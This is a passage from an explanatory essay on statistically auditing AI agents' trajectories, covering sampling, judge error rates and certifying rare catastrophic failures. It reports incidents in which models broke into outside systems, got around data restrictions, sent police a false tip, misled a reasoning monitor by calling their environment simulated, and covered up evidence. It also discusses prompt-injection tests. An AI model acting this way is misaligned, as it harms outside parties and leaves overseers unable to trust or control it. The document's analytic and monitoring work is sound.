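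Results also need to be weighted by stratum size when the auditor takes equal samples from strata of different sizes. Suppose the auditor reads 299 trajectories from each version and finds three deviations, all from the version that ran between May 10 and June 1. The estimated rate for that version is 1%. Since it handled about a quarter of the transfers, the estimate for the whole quarter is 0.25%. Dividing the 3 deviations by all 897 trajectories would overstate it as 0.33%.

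An auditor can only stratify by changes that someone has recorded. Bhardwaj describes a customer-support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right place on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the provider updated the model without telling anyone. One way to detect such a change is to run the same requests every day and compare how the agent handles them. In Bhardwaj's experiments, comparing summaries of the agents' steps and tool use detected a change in behavior 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates never did. Many changes in behavior will be harmless, but the auditor should consider starting a new stratum on the date of each one.

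### From one quarter to the next

A certificate for a past period gives no assurance about a system whose behavior later changes. The auditor's calculation covers only April to June because every transfer in that quarter could have been selected, and no later transfer could. If the vendor replaced the model on July 1, the July rate would still be unknown even if the auditor had read all 20,000 transfers from the quarter.

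Kaur argues that a larger sample can't make up for differences between the test and later use. Suppose an agent fails only on a certain kind of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of its later work. A test of any practical size will probably find no failures, yet the later failure rate could be close to 100%. Applying a result from one setting to another requires assuming that the two are alike, and the sample can't support that assumption.

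The mix of requests can change while the software stays the same. The company might open the agent to business customers, who pay many invoices in one run. An attacker might discover wording that gets past the filter and use it thousands of times in a week. If the company had certified the filter in June, the certification would still be accurate for June's requests, but the filter would no longer work.

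Conditions vary somewhat from quarter to quarter even if nobody makes a deliberate change, so for predicting the next quarter, the whole of the last one is a single cluster. If the correlation within a quarter were only 0.01, its effective sample size by the 1/ρ limit would be at most 100, even if the auditor read every transfer. Moderate samples from several quarters would be a better basis for prediction than an enormous sample from one, provided the agent stayed similar enough for the older quarters to be relevant. Few companies will have such a record, because models and instructions change every few weeks.

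## When the judge of a trajectory makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge, the person or model that reads each trajectory, recognises every deviation and never reports one that isn't there. Missed deviations and false reports are part of nonsampling risk, so a larger sample doesn't remove them, but an auditor who knows how often the judge errs can correct for some of them.

### Missed deviations and false alarms

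Sensitivity is the share of true deviations that the judge catches. Specificity is the share of sound trajectories that the judge clears, and the remainder is the false alarm rate. If the true deviation rate is p, the judge will report deviations at this rate:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. If 5% of trajectories contain a deviation, the judge flags 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 4.45%. That looks close to the truth, but only because the false alarms make up for most of the misses. An auditor who knows both error rates can solve for the true rate:

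p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives 0.0345 / 0.69, which is 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes errors.

In a zero-failure sample, false alarms are the easier problem. With this judge, a perfect control would pass a sample of 299 only about 5% of the time if every flag counted as a deviation. But the judge would flag only about three trajectories, and a careful person can reread them.

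Misses are harder because nobody rereads the trajectories that the judge cleared. A sampled trajectory now reveals a deviation with probability p × sensitivity, so the sample size becomes

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p × sensitivity)

For a tolerable rate of 1%, a judge with 70% sensitivity requires 427 trajectories, compared with 299 for a judge with perfect sensitivity. The table assumes 95% confidence and that people correctly dismiss all false alarms.

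| Judge's sensitivity | Sample needed to exclude 1% | Sample needed to exclude 0.1% | Rate that 299 clean trajectories exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 332 | 3,328 | 1.1% |
| 70% | 427 | 4,279 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 598 | 5,990 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2,995 | 29,956 | 10% |

The auditor also has to estimate the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches 35 of 50 known deviations, the estimate is 70%, but at 95% confidence the true figure could be as low as 58%. Using 58% raises the required sample to about 520 trajectories. The bounds on the sensitivity and the deviation rate each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the total risk of a wrong conclusion is up to 10%.

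A larger sample makes up for misses only if the judge has some chance of catching each deviation. Suppose 70% of unapproved transfers lack an approval record, and the judge always catches those. In the other 30%, the agent split one payment into several to stay under a threshold, and the judge never catches these. The sensitivity is again 70%, and a sample of 427 would seem to be enough. But if the agent starts splitting all its unapproved payments, the sensitivity falls to zero, and the judge will report a clean result even after reading every trajectory in the quarter. The auditor therefore needs a separate sensitivity for each known kind of deviation, and can't measure one for kinds nobody has thought of, because there are no examples to test the judge on.

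### How well models judge agents

Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested how well models judge agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). They gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file the agent had to read contained planted instructions to send the user's money or data to an outsider. Still others were innocent requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real harm could result.

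Two other models, a large one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights, graded each full trajectory as a pass or a fail. Human annotators graded the same trajectories on a separate sheet so that the models' grades wouldn't influence them. The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of trajectories, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

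In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. One task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges treated the request as innocent. In other tasks, an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge recorded an outright refusal even after noting that the agent had begun the task. UK AISI concludes that model judges can't yet reliably replace people.

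These disagreement rates mix misses with false alarms, so an auditor can't put them into the formulas. Roughly two-thirds of the trajectories in the exercise were failures. If 65 of 100 trajectories are failures and the judge disagrees with people on 23, it may have missed 23 failures, which means a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 100%. Or it may have caught every failure and wrongly flagged 23 of the 35 sound trajectories, which means a specificity of 34%. The judges' leniency suggests misses were the larger problem.

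The question in the exercise was also vaguer than an auditor's should be. Annotators had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and they sometimes disagreed about the same trajectory. An agent could also fail a task by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to use its tools. A much narrower question is whether a person approved the payee and amount before a payment was sent. A model that has the ledger and the approval records may answer that far more accurately, and newer models may be better judges in general. An auditor would still have to measure the judge's accuracy on the control being tested.

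Anthropic tested its monitors on three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in the automatic mode of its coding product would have stopped two of the three. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with any sensitivity above about 14%, so the test is weak evidence of whether the classifiers would stop the next incident.

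Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the run, caught two incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. The monitor relied on these statements and found no real harm. A judge that can be misled this way is likely to miss the deviations that an agent's reasoning persuasively excuses. The auditor could try showing the judge only the agent's actions and their results. Anthropic found that separate copies of Mythos 5, shown single tool results without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the incident.

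### Having a model read everything

A model could read all 200,000 of the quarter's trajectories for about $20,000, so a company might want to drop sampling, which would leave only the judge's errors.

Suppose 20 of the trajectories contain an unapproved transfer, a rate of 0.01%. The judge again catches 70% of deviations and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

| | Unapproved transfer | No unapproved transfer | Total |
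|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 2,000 | 2,014 |
| Cleared | 6 | 197,980 | 197,986 |

Only one flag in every 144 is a real deviation. People would need about 336 hours, at a cost of roughly $34,000, to read all the flags. A reader who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too quickly, which would lower the sensitivity of the whole process below 70%.

This is still an efficient way to find deviations. Someone reading trajectories at random would have to read 10,000 on average to find one. A company that wants to repair its approval rule would benefit from 14 examples.

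The flags are much less useful for estimating the deviation rate. If the auditor counts every flag as a deviation, the estimate is 1%, a hundred times too high. The correction formula gives the correct rate of 0.01% only if the auditor knows the false alarm rate almost exactly. If the auditor believes the false alarm rate is 0.9% when it is 1%, the formula gives a deviation rate of 0.15%, or about 310 unapproved transfers instead of 20. If the auditor believes it is 1.1%, the result is negative. To measure the false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to read about 38,000 sound trajectories. They could certify a deviation rate of 0.01% directly by reading about 30,000 trajectories and finding no deviations.

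A second judge may catch deviations that the first misses. If two judges each had a sensitivity of 70% and made unrelated mistakes, at least one would catch 91% of deviations. The number of false alarms would nearly double, to about 4,000. But judges' mistakes are often related, especially when both are copies of the same model, because a deviation that confuses one copy will probably confuse the other. Two different models are a better choice, since the judges in the joint exercise differed notably from each other.

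### Sampling what the model cleared

In a two-phase design, a model first flags or clears each trajectory, and people then read a random sample from each group. Suppose they read all 2,014 flagged trajectories and 299 of the 197,986 cleared ones. They confirm 14 deviations among the flagged trajectories and most likely find none among the 299 cleared ones.

The clean sample rules out a deviation rate of 1% or more among the cleared trajectories, but the model could still have missed up to about 1,970 deviations. The auditor can therefore claim only that the rate for the whole quarter, including the 14 confirmed deviations, is below about 1%. A clean random sample of 299 trajectories from the whole quarter would have supported the same claim without the model. To show that the model missed fewer than 20 deviations, people would have to read about 27,500 cleared trajectories and find no deviations.

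The number of cleared trajectories that people read therefore limits what the auditor can claim, however many trajectories the model has read. Reading flagged ones makes little difference to that limit. If people read only 300 of the 2,014 flagged trajectories and found two deviations, the flagged group could contain up to about 42, compared with a possible 1,970 in the cleared group. A company that mainly wants to find and fix failures should have its readers check flagged trajectories, but one that wants to publish a low rate should have them check cleared ones.

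The screen reduces the risk of rejecting a good control. A control with a deviation rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of failing a test that allows no deviations in a sample of 299 trajectories. If a model first screens out 70% of the deviations, the chance that a sample of 299 cleared trajectories includes at least one falls to about 9%. A deviation in that sample would still change the estimate a lot, because each sampled trajectory represents about 660 others.

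A screen can rule out more trajectories if it relies on a fact about the system. Only 20,000 of the quarter's trajectories involve a transfer. If the ledger shows that no money moved in the other 180,000, they can't contain an unapproved transfer and don't need to be sampled. Drawing the same 299 clean trajectories from the 20,000 then limits the number of deviations to at most about 200. This depends on the ledger being complete, which the auditor can check separately.

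### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, is a general method for correcting a model's labels with a small number of human ones. The model labels every item, people label a random sample of the same items, and the differences between them show how far off the model's average is. If a deviation counts as 1 and a sound trajectory as 0, then

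estimated rate = model's average over all trajectories + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

Suppose the agent must mention every fee that applies, but omits at least one in 10% of trajectories. A model judge catches 80% of these failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other trajectories, so it flags 9.8% of the 200,000 trajectories. People read a random 500 and find ten failures that the judge missed and nine false alarms. They therefore count one more failure than the judge did, a difference of 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points. Adding this to 9.8% gives a corrected estimate of 10.0%.

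The human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Adding the model's labels reduces it to about 1.7 points, and people would have to read nearly 1,200 trajectories to match that without the model. The auditor doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity in advance. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The method works much worse for rare deviations. With a true rate of 0.01% and a false alarm rate of 1%, almost every difference between the human and model labels is a false alarm. These false alarms make the estimate's variance about a hundred times larger than if the auditor had ignored the model. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the model's labels less weight when they match the human labels poorly. But here even the best weight reduces the human reading by only about half a percent.

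The usual margins of error also rely on the same kind of approximation as the textbook interval for a proportion, so they are unreliable when the human sample contains few or no deviations. The method treats the human labels as the truth, so if people and the model both miss split payments, their labels match and the method makes no correction.

### Searches of real transcripts

Even with a perfect judge, a review of a whole population can miss incidents if the search that assembles the population leaves out transcripts. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models in 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic later explained that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant runs so that it could disclose incidents quickly. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet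 access. Anthropic discovered them in August, while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

The wider search that followed covered 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. In the second stage, Claude read the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Those incidents comprised seven runs, so Claude read about 1.3 million transcripts for each run.

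Finding all four known incidents again is some evidence of sensitivity, but at 95% confidence it is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 47%. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others, since Anthropic had already found them once. Sampling the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside wouldn't help much, because someone would have to read about 14 million and find no incidents to show that fewer than 100 of the transcripts contained one. A better argument for the first stage, which requires no sampling, is that a model can hardly break into an outside system without some address appearing in the record. This argument assumes that the records are complete.

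Anthropic published these results on September 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which it published on October 9, describes less severe cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. According to Anthropic, the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

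Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages when it filled in a police tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the submission to July 18 and, citing TechCrunch, its discovery to September 28, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on October 7 or 8, and the police called the delay unacceptable. They hadn't known about the tip because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Probably nobody would have noticed the tip without Anthropic's own review.

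A more sensitive judge might also have missed the tip. Claude's instructions for that task prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". A judge that applied those rules literally could have cleared the run. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, but it already knew about those cases when it built them, so the tools could be much less sensitive to new kinds of misbehavior.

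Outside reviewers can check both the choice of transcripts and the definition of a failure. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Regular outside assessments would give the public a check on companies' own searches, but outside reviewers would face the same limits as the companies when estimating how many incidents a search had missed.

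METR's *Updates* describe three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in which METR researchers attacked the systems that monitor the companies' internal agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both. If an agent can exploit such a vulnerability, the monitor's sensitivity to that behavior may be close to zero, even if its average sensitivity on ordinary cases is high. In October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems. An auditor who relies on a judge should therefore make sure that the agent can't alter the trajectories the judge reads.

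## Why rare catastrophic failures escape sampling

Even with a perfect judge and complete logs, a company can learn little about catastrophic failures from a sample. A catastrophic failure is a deviation so harmful that even one in the period is unacceptable, such as an agent emptying the account where the company pools its customers' money.

A company might claim that no catastrophic failure happened last quarter, or that its agent and controls produce such failures below some rate. The first claim is about a finished list of trajectories, while the second is about the process that generated them. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a process that causes one catastrophe a year on average still has none in about 78% of quarters.

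### Finding a single event

If an auditor reads a random share f of the trajectories, the chance of missing a given catastrophe is 1 − f, and the chance of missing all k of them is about (1 − f)ᵏ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor must read a share of 1 − 0.05^(1/k). The table applies this to a larger company, whose agents complete 10 million trajectories a quarter.

| Catastrophes in the quarter | Share to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Trajectories to read | Chance that a sample of 2,995 includes one |
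|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9.5 million | 0.03% |
| 3 | 63% | 6.3 million | 0.09% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 295,000 | 3% |

At ten minutes per trajectory, reading 9.5 million would take people about 1.6 million hours and cost $158 million. A model could read them for $950,000 at 10 cents each. But if there is only one catastrophe and the model catches only 70% of deviations, it has at most a 70% chance of finding that catastrophe, even if it reads everything. With three catastrophes, the same model could have a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading about 90% of the trajectories.

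Many catastrophic failures are discovered without an audit. Customers notice missing money, for example, and reconciling the pooled account with the bank's records would check all 10 million trajectories for that kind of loss at once. A leak of customer records may go unnoticed for much longer, and random sampling is a poor way to look for it.

### From a clean quarter to a rate

If the company reads every trajectory with a perfect judge and finds no catastrophe, it can truthfully say that none happened. But by the rule of three, 10 million clean trajectories rule out only a catastrophe rate above about 3 in 10 million for the underlying process. At that rate, the process would cause about three catastrophes a quarter.

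Suppose the company would tolerate one catastrophe in ten years. It runs 400 million trajectories in that time, so the tolerable rate r is 2.5 in a billion. The upper bound from the clean quarter is 120 times as high. The argument that nobody can certify such a rate by watching the system has four premises:

1. The claim must put the rate of catastrophes below r.
2. The only evidence is operation without a catastrophe.
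3. At 95% confidence, this takes about 3/r independent trajectories.
4. That is more than anyone can observe while the system stays the same.

Here 3/r is 1.2 billion trajectories, or all of the company's traffic for 30 years. Even an agent ten times safer than required, averaging one catastrophe a century, would have a 26% chance of causing at least one in that time and breaking the failure-free record.

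Even at 50% confidence, the company would need 277 million trajectories, or nearly seven years of traffic. The fourth premise is weaker for very large operations. Thirty companies of this size could collect 1.2 billion trajectories in a year, and Anthropic's search for break-ins alone covered 481 million transcripts. But the pooled trajectories would be evidence about a single system only if all the companies used the same model, instructions, tools and controls. The second premise is probably the best one to challenge, since a company can also gather evidence about how a control is built.

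### Aircraft and reactors

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this isn't excessive because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

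*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

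Testers usually fix the bugs they find, so Butler and Finelli asked whether the trend of improvement could replace some testing. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. A permission check in payment software might qualify. At ten tests a second on each of 100 machines, it could process 1.2 billion test requests in two weeks. An agent is much slower and more expensive to test, and even at $1 per run, 1.2 billion runs would cost $1.2 billion.

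Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that confidence then depends on whether the test setup and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. For agents, that program is the judge. A judge with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 12 million of the 1.2 billion runs for people to reread.

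Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar result with a Bayesian calculation. They show that an observer who starts with no prior belief about the failure rate, and sees no failures for some period, should give even odds that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. By their formula, after one quarter without failures, the chance that the next ten years will also be free of them is only 2%. After 30 years without failures, it is 75%. An observer can be more confident sooner only by starting with a strong belief that the system is safe, which itself needs evidence.

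The aviation software standard of the time set no numerical requirement for software errors because its drafters had no method they trusted to verify one. It gave guidance on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this approach certifies the system on evidence that falls short of the requirement.

Guidelines for the British nuclear industry barred safety analyses from assuming that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so the plant needed separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. Testing can feasibly support a rate of one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. But by 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier plant.

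They also corrected readers who took their work to set a fixed limit on what anyone can certify. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. If the evidence can't support the required rate, they think society should decide openly whether to accept a less strict requirement, at least at first, or not to use the system.

### Cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

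That assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than people, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

Young (2020) disputes such large figures in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculating that millions of miles are enough to validate a fatal-crash target in California, the United States and China. For Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, his figure is 1.9 billion miles. So a strict enough benchmark requires an enormous test even by his more optimistic calculation.

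Self-driving cars have since provided a real example. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of crashes of all kinds, which found, from only about 50 million miles, 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers.

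Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the total has since reached 271 million miles, just short of RAND's minimum. Those miles also combine many software and hardware versions, so even a perfect record over that distance wouldn't certify the current version.

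A count of zero can mean little when failures are rare. Waymo (2026) estimates that a typical driver covering its 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have been in about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo had none, but a typical driver would also have had none about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Waymo is safer there. The much larger counts of injuries and airbag deployments are better evidence.

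Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, pilot programmes and regulations that change as evidence arrives. Waymo argues for each version's safety before releasing it, but it gathered its mileage by carrying the public. A company with an agent would likewise gather most of its evidence while the agent handles real customers' money. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's 2025 mailing-list post revisiting RAND's calculation, says that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

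### Multiplying small probabilities

A company might hope to reach a very low failure rate by combining controls. Suppose the agent's instructions, the payment software and the human approver each fail on one transfer in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three fail together on one transfer in a billion, and the company can check each control's rate with a few thousand failure-free trials.

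Engineers tried this with software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. For the transfer rule, a fraudulent request that looks routine could mislead both the agent and the approver.

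Testing whether versions fail independently would take as long as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together once in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure. Testers who took that result as evidence of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

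A similar calculation applies to catastrophes that require several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones that an agent must pass in order. An evaluator starts the agent at each milestone ten times, and the agent fails all forty times. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only ten attempts.

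The 169-attempt result, which comes from only forty tests, implies that the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is below about 6 in 100,000. Showing this directly would take roughly 61,000 failed runs of the whole task. But the result assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. A shared cause can break this assumption. If one leaked password lets the agent through all four milestones, its chance of finishing is at least its chance of finding the password.

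### Frequency and severity

A tolerable rate suits clerical errors because their harm adds up slowly. If an auditor reads 2,995 of the 10 million trajectories and finds no failures, there could still be up to 10,000 failures in the quarter. With the same sample and the same upper bound on the rate, the total loss could reach $200,000 if each failure is a wrong fee that costs $20 to refund, or $500 million if each empties an account holding $50,000.

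The auditor could estimate the average loss per trajectory instead, but this works badly when a few events cause most of the harm. Suppose one trajectory in a thousand has a $20 error, and one of the quarter's 10 million trajectories causes a $50 million loss. The small errors cost an average of 2 cents per trajectory, and the catastrophe adds $5.

A sample of 2,995 trajectories will probably contain about three small errors and has a 99.97% chance of missing the catastrophe. Auditors project a sample's losses to the whole population. In a PCAOB example, $3,000 of overstatements in one-twentieth of the items becomes $60,000 for all of them. If the trajectory sample misses the catastrophe, this method would give an average loss of about 2 cents per trajectory, which is about 250 times too low. In the rare sample that includes the catastrophe, it would give nearly $17,000, more than 3,000 times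 too high.

The estimate would be correct on average over many samples, but no single sample would give an answer near $5. The auditor would have no warning, because the usual margin of error comes from the variation within the sample. If the sample contained three $20 errors, that margin would be about 2 cents, so the wrong answer would look precise.

An auditor can still calculate the worst-case expected loss per trajectory by multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate by the largest possible loss. With a bound of 0.1% and a possible loss of $50 million, this is $50,000, which is too high to be useful. If the payment software reliably prevents any run from moving more than $10,000, the worst case falls to $10. This limit reduces the figure 5,000-fold without requiring the auditor to read more trajectories, though it still allows $100 million in losses over the quarter.

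### Failure types nobody has seen

A sample can also give some information about kinds of failure that it doesn't contain. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next item will be of a type not yet seen:

chance of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of items in the sample

To see why, we can set aside one trajectory from the sample and check whether its type of failure appears in the rest. The type will be missing from the rest exactly when it occurred only once in the full sample.

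Suppose the company reads 20,000 trajectories and finds 60 deviations of nine types, four of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that another trajectory contains a new type of failure is 4 in 20,000, or 0.02%. Over 10 million trajectories, that is about 2,000 failures of types the company has never seen and may have no control for. The company would learn from this estimate that its list of known failures is incomplete, which it couldn't learn from the overall deviation rate of 0.3%.

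The estimate doesn't show how harmful the unseen types are, so all 2,000 failures could be trivial or one could be a catastrophe. The estimate also depends on how finely the company classifies failures, since splitting a type into several will usually create more types that occurred only once. If the sample contains no deviations at all, the estimate is zero, and the auditor has to use the upper bound of about 3/n instead. Any estimate from this month's trajectories can also become obsolete if an attacker invents a new method next month.

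Evidence from older software suggests that very rare faults can be numerous. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test would probably not reveal any particular one of these faults, but a system with 1,000 of them would have an error from one of them about every five years. Fixing the fault responsible would hardly change that rate, because 999 would remain.

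### Reading every high-stakes item

Auditors of financial statements deal with rare, expensive errors by examining every item where one could occur, instead of sampling those items. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they consider sampling risk unjustified. These may include any item that could by itself contain an error as large as the total the auditor can tolerate. The auditor samples only from the rest.

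Suppose 150 of the company's 20,000 transfers are above $50,000. A person could read the trajectories behind all 150 in 25 hours. The auditor could then say, with no sampling error, whether any large transfer lacked approval, and use a sample for the others.

Auditors can also make an item's chance of selection proportional to its value, a method called monetary-unit sampling. Suppose the 20,000 transfers total $100 million. The auditor shuffles the ledger, picks 299 dollars spaced evenly through the total, about $334,000 apart, and reads the trajectory behind each one. The sample always includes any transfer at least as large as that interval, while a $5,000 transfer has a 1.5% chance of selection. If every selected transfer was approved, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the money, or $1 million, moved without approval. If the auditor instead sampled 299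 transfers with equal probability and found that all were approved, the claim would be that fewer than 200 transfers lacked approval, but those could include the largest ones.

Both methods require the auditor to know what is at stake before reading the trajectory. The ledger records the amount of a transfer, but many other harms have no recorded amount. An agent answering a question about fees could send a customer database to the wrong person, and monetary-unit sampling would never select that run because the ledger would show nothing. Few auditors would have listed the run that produced Claude's false police tip as high-stakes.

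An auditor could rank trajectories by what the agent had permission to do. If only 2,000 runs could use a tool that moves money out of the pooled account, the auditor could read all of them. This works well if the company gives each run only the permissions it needs. If all 10 million runs have access to the same powerful tools, the high-stakes group is the whole population. The documented permissions must also match the real ones. In Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, a list based on the intended permissions would have left out the runs that mattered.

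A model could instead score each trajectory for danger, and people could read the highest-scoring 1%. If one trajectory in a quarter is catastrophic and the score puts 80% of catastrophes in that group, people have an 80% chance of reading it, compared with 1% if they read the same number at random. But the company has to know that the figure is 80%. To show at 95% confidence that the score catches at least 95% of catastrophes, the company would need 59 past catastrophes, all scored in the top 1%. A company with a good safety record has none to test the score on, and near misses or staged attacks may not resemble the catastrophe it fears.

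## Other evidence about rare failures

A company that has never had a catastrophe can still test how its controls would handle one. Testers can create dangerous situations as often as they like instead of waiting for one to arise among 10 million ordinary trajectories.

### Staging the dangerous situation

Two things have to happen before a control fails catastrophically. A demand has to arise, and the control has to miss it. So

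catastrophe rate = share of trajectories with a demand × chance that the control misses a demand

Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 contains planted instructions to empty the pooled account, and a filter is the only safeguard. Testers write 299 such instructions, run the agent on each, and the filter stops them all. With 95% confidence, the filter misses fewer than 1% of instructions like these, so fewer than one trajectory in a million ends in catastrophe. An auditor reading ordinary trajectories would need about 3 million without a catastrophe to support the same claim.

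At 10 million trajectories a quarter, a catastrophe rate of one in a million would still mean ten catastrophes a quarter. The company's target of one catastrophe in ten years, or 2.5 per billion trajectories, requires a miss rate of at most 1 in 40,000. Showing that takes about 120,000 staged demands without a miss. At $1 per run, these would cost $120,000, while the same evidence from ordinary runs would cost $1.2 billion.

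The multiplication doesn't assume independence, because the second factor is the miss rate among trajectories that contain a demand. But the auditor rarely knows either factor exactly. If the auditor uses an upper bound for each, the risks that the bounds are wrong add up, so allowing 2.5% for each keeps the total at 5%. The filter then needs 368 staged demands instead of 299. Bounding the share of trajectories that contain a demand takes a random sample of about 36,900 trajectories with no demand in it, or 100,000 with at most three. At ten minutes per trajectory, people would need more than 6,000 hours to review even the smaller sample, so finding out how often demands occur can take far more work than testing the filter.

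A complete record can replace that sample. If the access log shows that only 1,000 of the 10 million runs could use the tool that moves money out of the pooled account, then at most 1 in 10,000 runs contained a demand. This limit holds only for the quarter the log covers. An attacker who finds a promising wording could send it 100,000 times the next quarter, and the same filter would then let through up to a hundred times as many attacks.

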